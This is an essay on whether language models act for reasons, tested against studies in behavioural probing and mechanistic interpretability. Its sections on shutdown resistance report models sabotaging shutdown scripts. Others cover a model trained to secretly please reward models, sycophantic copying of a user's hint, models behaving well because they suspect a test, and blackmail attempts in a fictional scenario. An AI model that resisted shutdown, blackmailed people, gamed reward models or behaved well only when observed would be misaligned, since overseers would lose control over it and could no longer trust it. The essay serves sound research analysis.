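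Even there, the reply shows only that a language model can't store every conversation. It can still store some. If a famous proof appeared many times in its training data, always with praise, the model might approve it much as Block's machine would. A researcher can test for this by inserting an error into the proof, as Petrov and colleagues did with competition problems, and seeing whether the model still approves it. Even when the model isn't looking up an answer, it could be relying on a large collection of shortcuts instead of checking the proof.

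An interpretivist could also accept the conclusion that Block finds absurd. In 1971 Dennett was already treating chess computers as intentional systems, regardless of what they were made of, how they originated or whether they were conscious. If the right pattern of behaviour is enough for having beliefs, then Block's machine has beliefs. This position is consistent, but it implies that the machine can have a reason without doing anything with it. The machine would count as approving the proof because it was valid, even though none of the machine's states had anything to do with validity.

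For anyone talking to the machine, the intentional stance would be the only practicable way to anticipate its replies. Each reply also has a simple explanation without goals, which is that the machine found a match and printed the next line, and List might use this to exclude the machine as he excludes the chess computer. But nobody could use that explanation to predict which line the machine will print without the table, and nobody could survey the table. List's better answer is that the stance's success was only evidence, and that a look inside the machine outweighs it. That answer protects his position, but it concedes that behaviour alone can't settle the matter.

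### Sixteen questions and one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a prediction test to assess how good language models' behaviour is as evidence of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case they asked sixteen separate questions. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

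Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One version might be an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least a third. Another might be a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. In the third, missing a case might be twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. These are the same decision for anyone who simply maximises the expected result, so a model with a settled view about the patient should make the same choice in all three.

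Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number could account for all sixteen answers. They assumed that for each case the model has a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, and that its chance of choosing to act, Pr(act), rises with *z* according to

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants fitted to each question. In cases they had kept aside, they estimated *z* from the likelihood questions alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. An unconstrained *z* could encode almost any behaviour, so the requirement that a higher degree of belief always favour acting does much of the work. It is also what entitles them to call the number a belief.

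For highly capable models, the predictions were good. When a model's real answers to two cases differed, the prediction ordered them correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number also accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. They also tended to require a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models. The paper's discussion contrasts "early" models with highly capable ones, but Smolin and Wilder ranked the models by a capability index rather than release date, so the trend they found is across capability levels. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

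A further experiment came closer to a causal test. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked for repeated probability judgements after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation between answers on the same case. Decisions made after one piece of reasoning were also usually easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same piece than from those stated after another. The belief, if it is one, seems to change as the model reasons, and the decisions change with it.

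Smolin and Wilder decline to conclude that the models have beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny this, and they leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Their tasks were also single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Block's machine would do very well on their test if its programmers were consistent.

The study also doesn't provide enough to attribute reasons, because it estimates the belief component of a primary reason but not the pro attitude. If a model consistently put a patient's risk at 30% and recommended screening, the estimate would not show whether it did so for the patient's sake or because users tend to approve of caution.

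### Intention as a counterfactual

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for an agent's goal, meaning the outcome it intends to bring about by acting. They ask what the agent would do if that outcome were certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money regardless, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still want to start the fire, so the car's destruction was only a side effect.

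More exactly, an agent following a plan π intends the outcomes Y if there is some alternative plan π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed),

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. EU is the utility the agent expects, given its own beliefs about what causes what, and "Y fixed" means that the outcomes in Y happen just as they would have under π. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 20. Burning it brings him 80. Leaving it alone with the payout certain brings him 100, so the payout passes. Leaving it alone with only the wrecked car certain brings him nothing, so the car doesn't. (The full definition also lets an agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.)

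Nobody can infer a language model's utilities from its replies, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition of intention. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an observer fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best available plan under any change to its environment and would leave a default plan only for a strictly better one. They think GPT-4, the model they tested, is arguably close enough to such an agent for the behavioural test to be informative.

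In the researchers' first example, a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. The researchers then add a sentence to the user's message saying that an ambulance is already on its way, and GPT-4 tells him to chew an aspirin, provided he isn't allergic. The added sentence makes it certain that he will get medical help, and GPT-4 stops urging him to seek it. By the behavioural test, then, the purpose of the first reply was to get him help. This is an experiment on causes because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect, even though they didn't examine the model's activations.

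In another example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions, which happened to be for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the researchers added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the added sentence named it, or that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4. Changing an input tests for a single reason only if the change affects nothing else that influences the model's behaviour, and a sentence of English usually carries more than one piece of information.

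The definition also has trouble with Davidson's own case. Suppose the poisoner values ending Charles's pain at 10, being rid of him at 10, and the risk of prison at -4. Poisoning Charles is then worth 16 to him. If just one of the two outcomes were certain anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he would still poison Charles. If both were certain, doing nothing would be worth 20, so he wouldn't. The definition therefore counts both outcomes as intended, even if he acted on only one of the two motives. Ward and colleagues derive intentions from what an agent values and believes, so in a case like this they can't distinguish a reason the agent acted on from one he had but didn't act on. The behavioural test doesn't restore the distinction, because a poisoner who acted only from mercy, but would have acted on the other motive if necessary, might respond to every change in the same way as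 one who acted on both.

The behavioural test also fails to rule out deviant causal chains. Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and the thought of letting go makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip unintentionally. If the other man had been about to climb off anyway, the climber would not have become nervous and would have held on. Because his behaviour changes when the outcome would happen anyway, the test wrongly classifies his letting go as intentional.

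### Why did the models resist being shut down?

Behavioural experiments can still reveal a lot about which reason a model acted on when the candidate reasons predict different behaviour, as in a dispute about shutdown. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, set models a series of maths problems on a computer and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models, above all OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. This looked like a wish to survive, but it might also have been an attempt to finish the maths.

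In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate these explanations. Their version told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting tasks until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. On the third request, a warning appeared that the next one would shut the machine down. A model that kept requesting tasks as instructed would therefore never submit its answers. The researchers counted a model as complying only if its next action was to request another task, so a model that first tried to save its work counted as resisting.

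The researchers ran each version of the instructions 1,000 times on Gemini. Without advance warning of a shutdown, it complied 7% of the time, and most often it tried to submit early, save its results or read the files involved. When the first message said that a shutdown warning might appear and that it must comply, it did so 84% of the time. In the remaining runs it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. When the message made clear that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, Gemini complied in every run, even when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under these clearer instructions, in 500 runs each.

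The most useful experiment used the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. In the first set-up, a model had to stay switched on to finish the task, so resistance was evidence of both a survival motive and a motive to finish the task. In this version the task was already over and only survival was at stake. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, with the completed task as the fixed outcome. The result suggests that the models had resisted in order to finish the task.

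It is less clear whether "ambiguity" is the right name for the explanation. A critic commenting on the post argued that the models had seen that being switched off would stop them from finishing their task, and had counted this against allowing shutdown until an explicit instruction outweighed it. On that description, the models did resist shutdown for a reason, but only as a means of finishing the task. A defender of the post replied that an instruction to do a task, together with the fact that a shutdown would prevent it, explains everything observed, without any general drive to survive. The two sides largely agree about the models' motive in this environment but disagree about how worrying it is, since almost any goal would supply the same motive. Ward and colleagues would call such resistance intentional. In one of their examples, a robot that fetches coffee intends to prevent people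 from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee otherwise.

Palisade's results are also hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced the resistance without ending it. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's own account, quotes wording as strong as the instruction that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that resistance also depended on where the instruction was placed. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their standing instructions there. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own. They conclude that behaviour this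 sensitive to wording is a poor guide to whether a model values its survival.

Their results don't rule out a weak preference, as they acknowledge. A clear instruction might outweigh it. The threat to wipe the model was meant to reveal such a preference, but they combined it with the instructions that had already produced perfect compliance. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so they could have missed a small effect. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, because compliance could have fallen noticeably.

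### When varying the input is enough

The shutdown experiments worked because the researchers could remove one candidate reason and leave the other in place. The same approach suits the user's proof, where the candidate reasons are the proof's validity and the user's confidence. Researchers could send four versions of the message, with the proof valid or invalid and the user confident or not. They would need to send each version many times because a model's replies vary between runs.

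| Valid, confident user | Valid, neutral user | Flawed, confident user | Flawed, neutral user | What the approval depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | objects | objects | validity |
| approves | objects | approves | objects | the user's confidence |
| approves | objects | objects | objects | both together |
| approves | approves | approves | objects | either one |

The first two patterns answer Davidson's challenge for these two candidates, provided that the model has reasons at all. In the first, the user's confidence makes no difference to the reply, so that confidence wasn't the reason for it. This is still an inference from other runs to the one the user cares about, but we make the same inference about people when we say that a friend who tells everyone the truth was being truthful this time. The third pattern shows that neither consideration would have been enough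 alone.

In the fourth pattern, the model approves valid proofs from anyone and approves anything from a confident user. When a confident user sends a valid proof, the model may have responded to the validity, to the confidence or to both, and sending the message again in another form won't show which. Mary with her asparagus and the poisoner with two sufficient motives are in the same position. Any difference lies in what happened between the message and the reply on that occasion, so researchers would have to look there, for example by intervening on the model's activations.

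Input experiments also fail when researchers can't separate two candidate reasons. Valid proofs may usually be better written than flawed ones, but a researcher can write a flawed proof elegantly and see how the model judges it. Other pairs of reasons are harder to separate. Suppose that the people who rated a model's replies in training always rewarded correct assessments of proofs. A model that aims to assess proofs correctly and one that aims to say whatever such raters would reward will then give the same verdict on every proof the raters could judge. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a proof that the raters would get wrong, and would need to know that they were wrong, which is impossible if nobody can check the proof.

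A model may also behave differently because it treats its situation as an experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini itself to classify the model's written reasoning just after the shutdown warning, and people checked a sample of its classifications. In 33% of the runs where the model failed to comply, this reasoning included speculation about whether the warning was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the failures after an advance warning, which were fewer. One comment in the discussion compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. A player who looks for a way round the announcement doesn't show how he would respond to a real fire alarm.

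Suspicion of this kind adds a candidate reason that the researcher didn't intend to include. If the suspicion stayed constant, it would do little harm to comparisons between versions of a message. But changing the wording may also change the suspicion. An instruction that puts the shutdown above everything else might work by settling which task has priority, or by making clear to the model that the shutdown isn't a puzzle. Either would raise compliance to 100%. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would still look the same as a model with better reasons until it met a case it took to be real.

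## What can interpretability show about why a model produced an output?

When a confident user submits a valid proof, and either the proof's validity or the user's confidence would be enough for the model to approve it, only the model's internals can show which one led to the approval. Someone with access to the model's weights can record every activation between the message and the reply, but the recording doesn't show which activations affected the reply.

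Researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can tell valid proofs from flawed ones, the activations carry information about validity, but the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this problem with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond was using the word for anything.

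To find out what a network uses to produce an output, researchers have to intervene on it. Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. We can rarely run such experiments on people. For example, we can't repeat the Battle of Trafalgar without Nelson's wish for glory. But a researcher can rerun a model on the same message, with the same weights, and change a single number in its computation.

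Examining a model's internals can also explain effects that experiments on its inputs only detect. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. This showed that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

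### Removing a state, replacing it or adding one

An ablation removes a state and lets the model carry on without it. The researcher runs the model on the message as far as a chosen layer, sets the activation of interest to zero, and has the later layers compute from the altered numbers. If the state corresponds to a direction v in activation space, scaled to length 1, she subtracts only the part of the activations h that lies along it:

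h′ = h − (h · v)v

If removing the direction that represents a state lowers the score of "correct", the state was helping to raise that score in that run. But the removal may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the fall could come from general damage. Researchers can check for this by also removing random directions. If removing the state's direction doesn't lower the score, the state may still have contributed, because other parts of the network can sometimes make up for the loss.

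Activation patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from another run:

1. Run the model on the original message and note the scores of the possible answers.
2. Run it on a contrasting message, such as the same one with an error in the proof, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original message again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers compute from this mixture, and compare the scores with those from step 1.

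A patch supports the contrastive claim that the state carries some of the effect of the difference between the two messages. This helps explain why the model wrote "correct" rather than "incorrect", given that the proof was valid rather than flawed.

Steering adds a state, by adding some multiple α of a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

If steering changes the reply, the state can produce that change. But the state may have been weak or absent in the original run, so steering doesn't show that it produced the original reply. Steering can also use unnatural strengths. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku treat requests for an antonym as requests for a synonym by adding features at six times their normal strength. Davidson's distinction between a reason someone had and the reason he acted on applies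 here. Steering can show that a state could have moved the model, as the poisoner's wish to be rid of Charles could have moved him. Ablation and patching are better evidence about whether it did.

### The proof, with invented numbers

Researchers often measure the effect of a patch on the gap between two answers. Let G be the model's score for "correct" minus its score for "incorrect". Because of the way the model converts scores into probabilities, "correct" is e^G times as probable as "incorrect". The patching effect of a state is the change in the gap,

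E = G(original) − G(patched),

and the normalised effect divides this by the change that results from swapping the whole input:

E / (G(original) − G(whole input swapped)).

Suppose the gap is 2.0 when a confident user sends a valid proof, so "correct" is about 7.4 times as probable as "incorrect". A researcher believes she has found one state for "proof is valid" and another for "user is confident". In one run, she replaces the validity state with one from a message with a flawed proof. In a separate run, she replaces the confidence state with one from a message from a neutral user. The numbers are invented.

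| State replaced | Gap after the patch | Gap after swapping the whole input | Patching effect | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof is valid | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% |
| User is confident | −0.4 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 / 3.0 = 80% |

If we count only the tokens "correct" and "incorrect", replacing the validity state has little effect, and "correct" still has a probability of about 85%. Replacing the confidence state instead lowers that probability to about 40%, which flips the answer. In this run, then, the user's confidence contributed far more to the approval than the proof's validity did.

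To compare how much the two considerations mattered, the researcher needs the effects before normalisation. A normalised effect measures what share of an input difference's influence passes through a particular state. This helps locate where in the network the model handles validity, but it doesn't measure the size of that influence. Swapping in a flawed proof changed the gap by only 0.4, so the validity of the proof had little influence, even though 75% of it passed through the state. The normalised effects alone, 75% and 80%, would wrongly suggest that the two considerations mattered about equally.

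She also can't treat those effects as shares of the verdict and say that confidence was responsible for 89% of the approval. The effects add up to 2.7, which is more than the original gap, and replacing both states at once might change the gap by a different amount.

She can use the numbers to test a more charitable explanation, that the user's confidence led the model to assess the proof as valid. If so, replacing the confidence state should also weaken the validity state, and should lose most of its effect on the answer if she holds the validity state at its original value. But replacing the validity state with one from a flawed proof moved the gap by only 0.3, so a change in the model's assessment could account for little of the 2.4. This assumes that the state she labelled "proof is valid" is the main place where the model represents validity. If that state is only a minor part of the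 representation, her conclusion is wrong even though her measurements were correct.

### How an attribution graph works

Ablation and patching test states that a researcher already has in mind. Attribution graphs help to find them. Lindsey and colleagues use a method introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first build something easier to read:

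1. They train a replacement model, in which features stand in for the neurons that process each token's numbers. Few of these features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million.
2. For a given prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and treat them as fixed. They also add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement's numbers and the original's.
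3. They calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output, draw the features as nodes and the effects as arrows, and delete whatever contributes little.
4. They name the features by reading texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.
5. They intervene on the original model to see whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

The graph alone supports a claim about the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until interventions provide evidence for it. Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the intervention method guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

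"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples were chosen from these successes. The error nodes in the graphs can't be interpreted, and the graphs don't trace what produced the attention patterns. The paper describes its examples as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism at work in one context but not how common that mechanism is.

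### Two steps to Austin and a planned rhyme

In the simplest of these examples, about Dallas, replacing Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The graph has separate features for the state and for the request for a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

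The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the model was working out the answer and using a shortcut at the same time. "It said Austin because it had identified the state as Texas" is true, since changing the state changed the answer, but it omits the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these in almost every prompt they investigated.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies planning by having a model complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it produces one token at a time, didn't simply improvise until it needed a rhyme.

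Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model change its wording in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Steering at other tokens, tested in one poem, had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their replacement model lacks the relevant features.

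People also do one thing for the sake of another that comes later, and Löhrer and Sehon treat such purposes as an alternative to causes. In the couplet, the model's choice of "like" had both a purpose and a cause. The model wrote "like" to lead up to "rabbit", and a state that already represented "rabbit" helped cause that choice.

### A sum and a cosine

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the graph. Because the graphs leave out so much, not finding it is weaker evidence than finding the other two paths. But even if the model did use this method, its explanation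 omitted most of what they found.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature on text that didn't ask for a sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active as the model predicted the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This result supports their label for the feature better than more sums would, because the feature had the same effect in a very different context.

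The next example is closer to the case of the user with the proof. The model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written working looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, the model had divided the user's 4 by the 5 it would later multiply by, and given the result as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

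When the researchers then varied the user's suggestion, the model's working consistently arrived at whatever answer he suggested. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the model always reached the correct answer, whatever the user said. These experiments are strong evidence that the figure 0.8 in the original problem came from the hint rather than a calculation.

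The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved, but these would have affected what the model attended to, which their method doesn't trace. A student who can't calculate a cosine might rely on a friend's answer because the friend is good at maths, or because she wants to please him. Either way, she would divide 4 by 5. The graph shows where the number came from, but not which of these cases the model more closely resembles.

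### When a model fails to do something

A graph traces the features that were active, so it is hard to use one to explain why a model *didn't* do something. In one example, a user asked the model to put together the first letters of some words, which spelled "bomb", and to say how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, separate features contributed separate letters, and no features combined these into the idea of a bomb before the model had written the word, so the delay need not have been a sign of willingness.

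This doesn't explain why the model didn't refuse once it had written the word. The researchers suspected that it hadn't yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. When they tested this by adding a feature for making a bomb at that point, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately. Ward and colleagues guessed at something similar when GPT-4 translated instructions for an explosive, but they couldn't examine the model's internals. The steering experiment makes ignorance a plausible explanation of Claude's delay, but it doesn't exclude others, because a strong enough push towards recognising danger might produce a refusal whatever had caused the delay.

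### Chocolate soup

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Behaviour alone may not reveal this aim. The model had learned about the reward models' supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, from fictional documents.

A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that the researchers tried, regardless of topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversational format. The model also added a pointless verse about its own poem, another behaviour that the reward models supposedly rate highly. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to 12%.

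When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contains a weak path from the bias features to this answer and stronger paths from ordinary features related to herbs and cooking, perhaps because training also gave the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. But pushing the bias features in the opposite direction changed the answer to "vegetables".

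Both paths helped to cause the answer, but the two measurements rank them differently. The habit made the larger contribution. The intervention suggests that the answer also depended on the bias features, but pushing a feature below zero does more than remove it. Without a run in which the features were only removed, we can't tell whether the habit would have been enough to produce the answer. If pleasing the reward models was a reason and the habit wasn't, "it said chocolate to please them" is at least part of the explanation, though possibly a small part.

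The example also makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew that the model had a hidden aim and what the aim was. Looking for an aim that nobody planted is much harder.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later study of Claude models, takes a different approach to finding states. If a researcher changes an activation very slightly, the scores of all later tokens shift slightly too. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how the model's final layer responds to such changes. For each earlier layer, the researchers averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then calculated

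lens(h) = softmax(W J h),

where h is the activation, J the averaged Jacobian, and W the matrix that the model uses to turn its final numbers into scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from the use the model makes of it in one context.

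Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens's list for the middle layers includes "spider", though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activations lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new step 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

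The researchers tested whether the swap had inserted the new answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". They compared swapping the hidden step with swapping the answers themselves, and found that swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, as we would expect if the model uses "spider" to work out "8".

A related experiment bears on deviant causes, such as a validity feature that merely triggers a stock compliment. The researchers asked several questions about France, such as its capital, its language and its continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. The model answered each question correctly for China, whereas a stock response wouldn't adapt to the question. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.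 They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form.

The study also shows why a state's presence is a poor guide to its effect. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" ranked high in the lens's list whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

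The size of a state also does not determine how much it affects the output. For 90 prompts with a hidden step, the researchers split the model's representation of that step into a part along the lens's directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the lens directions at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the lens part.

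### Tracing a simple decision

The researchers also used the lens to study a choice the model made. The model read a record of its past choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It was told to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to reply with a single letter. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, only the one that fitted the outcome was strongly present in the lens's list. When the researchers swapped the two strategies inside the model, its choice flipped, both from A to B and from B to A.

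This is closer to acting for a reason than the spider example is, because the state represents something to do and the model does it. That doesn't settle whether the state is an intention, which is harder to tell because the lens lists separate words without showing how they fit together. If "proof", "valid" and "user" all appeared while the model was reading the user's message, it might be representing that the proof is valid or that the user believes it is, which would be different reasons for the same reply. The lens can also miss the many concepts that have no single-token name.

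An empty list wouldn't rule out a reason either. Anthropic says in its summary that these representations play no part in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. If a model had approved so many proofs that it now approved them automatically, the list might include neither validity nor confidence, even though either could still be the cause.

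Outsiders can do little to check such findings on the models concerned, because most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which supports the method but not the particular results about Claude. Orgad and colleagues also criticize many studies for predicting only a single next token, when people use models to write whole replies. This limitation matters more when a model writes a page of comments on a proof than when it gives a one-word verdict.

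They add that ordinary prompting and further training often steer models better than interpretability methods do. This is a serious criticism of those methods as tools for control, but it is weaker against their use in explanation, because a patch that moves a score only slightly can still show that a state contributed to that score.

### Did the model behave well because it suspected a test?

The 2026 study also tried to remove such a suspicion from inside the model. It tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

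Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them its reasoning included a statement that the situation was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's list while the model was still reading. When the researchers ablated the directions for these and similar words, including "scenario", "simulation" and "experiment", such statements appeared in only 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

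So the suspicion, or at least something those directions represent, was one cause of the good behaviour. The ablation may also have removed doubts about whether an email is genuine, for instance, since "fake" and "mock" can express those as well. The suspicion wasn't the only cause, since the model still declined in the other 167 runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

This is good evidence about the model's tendencies, but weaker evidence about why it refused in any single run. Suppose the model called the scenario a test and declined, but would also have declined without that suspicion. Its disapproval of blackmail might have caused the refusal. Or the suspicion might have caused it, with the disapproval as a backup, like the taste of Mary's asparagus. The ablation gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how much each state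 contributed to the refusal in the original run.

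## Is there a single correct causal account of an output?

A programmer could use either of two procedures to build the model described earlier, which approves a proof if either the proof is valid or the user sounds confident. The first procedure checks the proof and considers the user's tone only if the proof fails. The second considers the tone and checks the proof only if the user sounds unsure. Both give the same reply to every message. But when a confident user sends a valid proof, the first approves it only because it is valid, and the second only because the user sounds confident.

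Meeting Davidson's challenge requires identifying the reason the model acted on, so it matters which procedure the model uses. If researchers could match its activations equally well to two different procedures, looking inside the model would still leave them with two rationales and no way to choose between them.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers often make the idea of a match precise with causal abstraction. A simple causal model, such as an algorithm with a few variables, is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

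τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition says that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

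Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. They see two pairs of objects and have to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a third for whether those two answers agree.

Suppose a small network has two neurons that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers standing for the first two objects. Both neurons are at zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so τ can map "these two neurons are equal" to "the first pair matches". To test this, a researcher runs the network on two matching pairs, for which the correct output is "yes", but patches in the two neurons' activations from a run in which the first pair differed. Changing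 the algorithm's first variable in the same way changes its output to "no", and the network should also output "no". A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests it passes.

Trained networks rarely divide the work so neatly between neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned this puzzle. Researchers could find the algorithm in it only after rotating the activation space, so that the variables corresponded to directions instead of particular neurons. The translation therefore needs some freedom, but too much freedom makes a match meaningless.

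### Counting the accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

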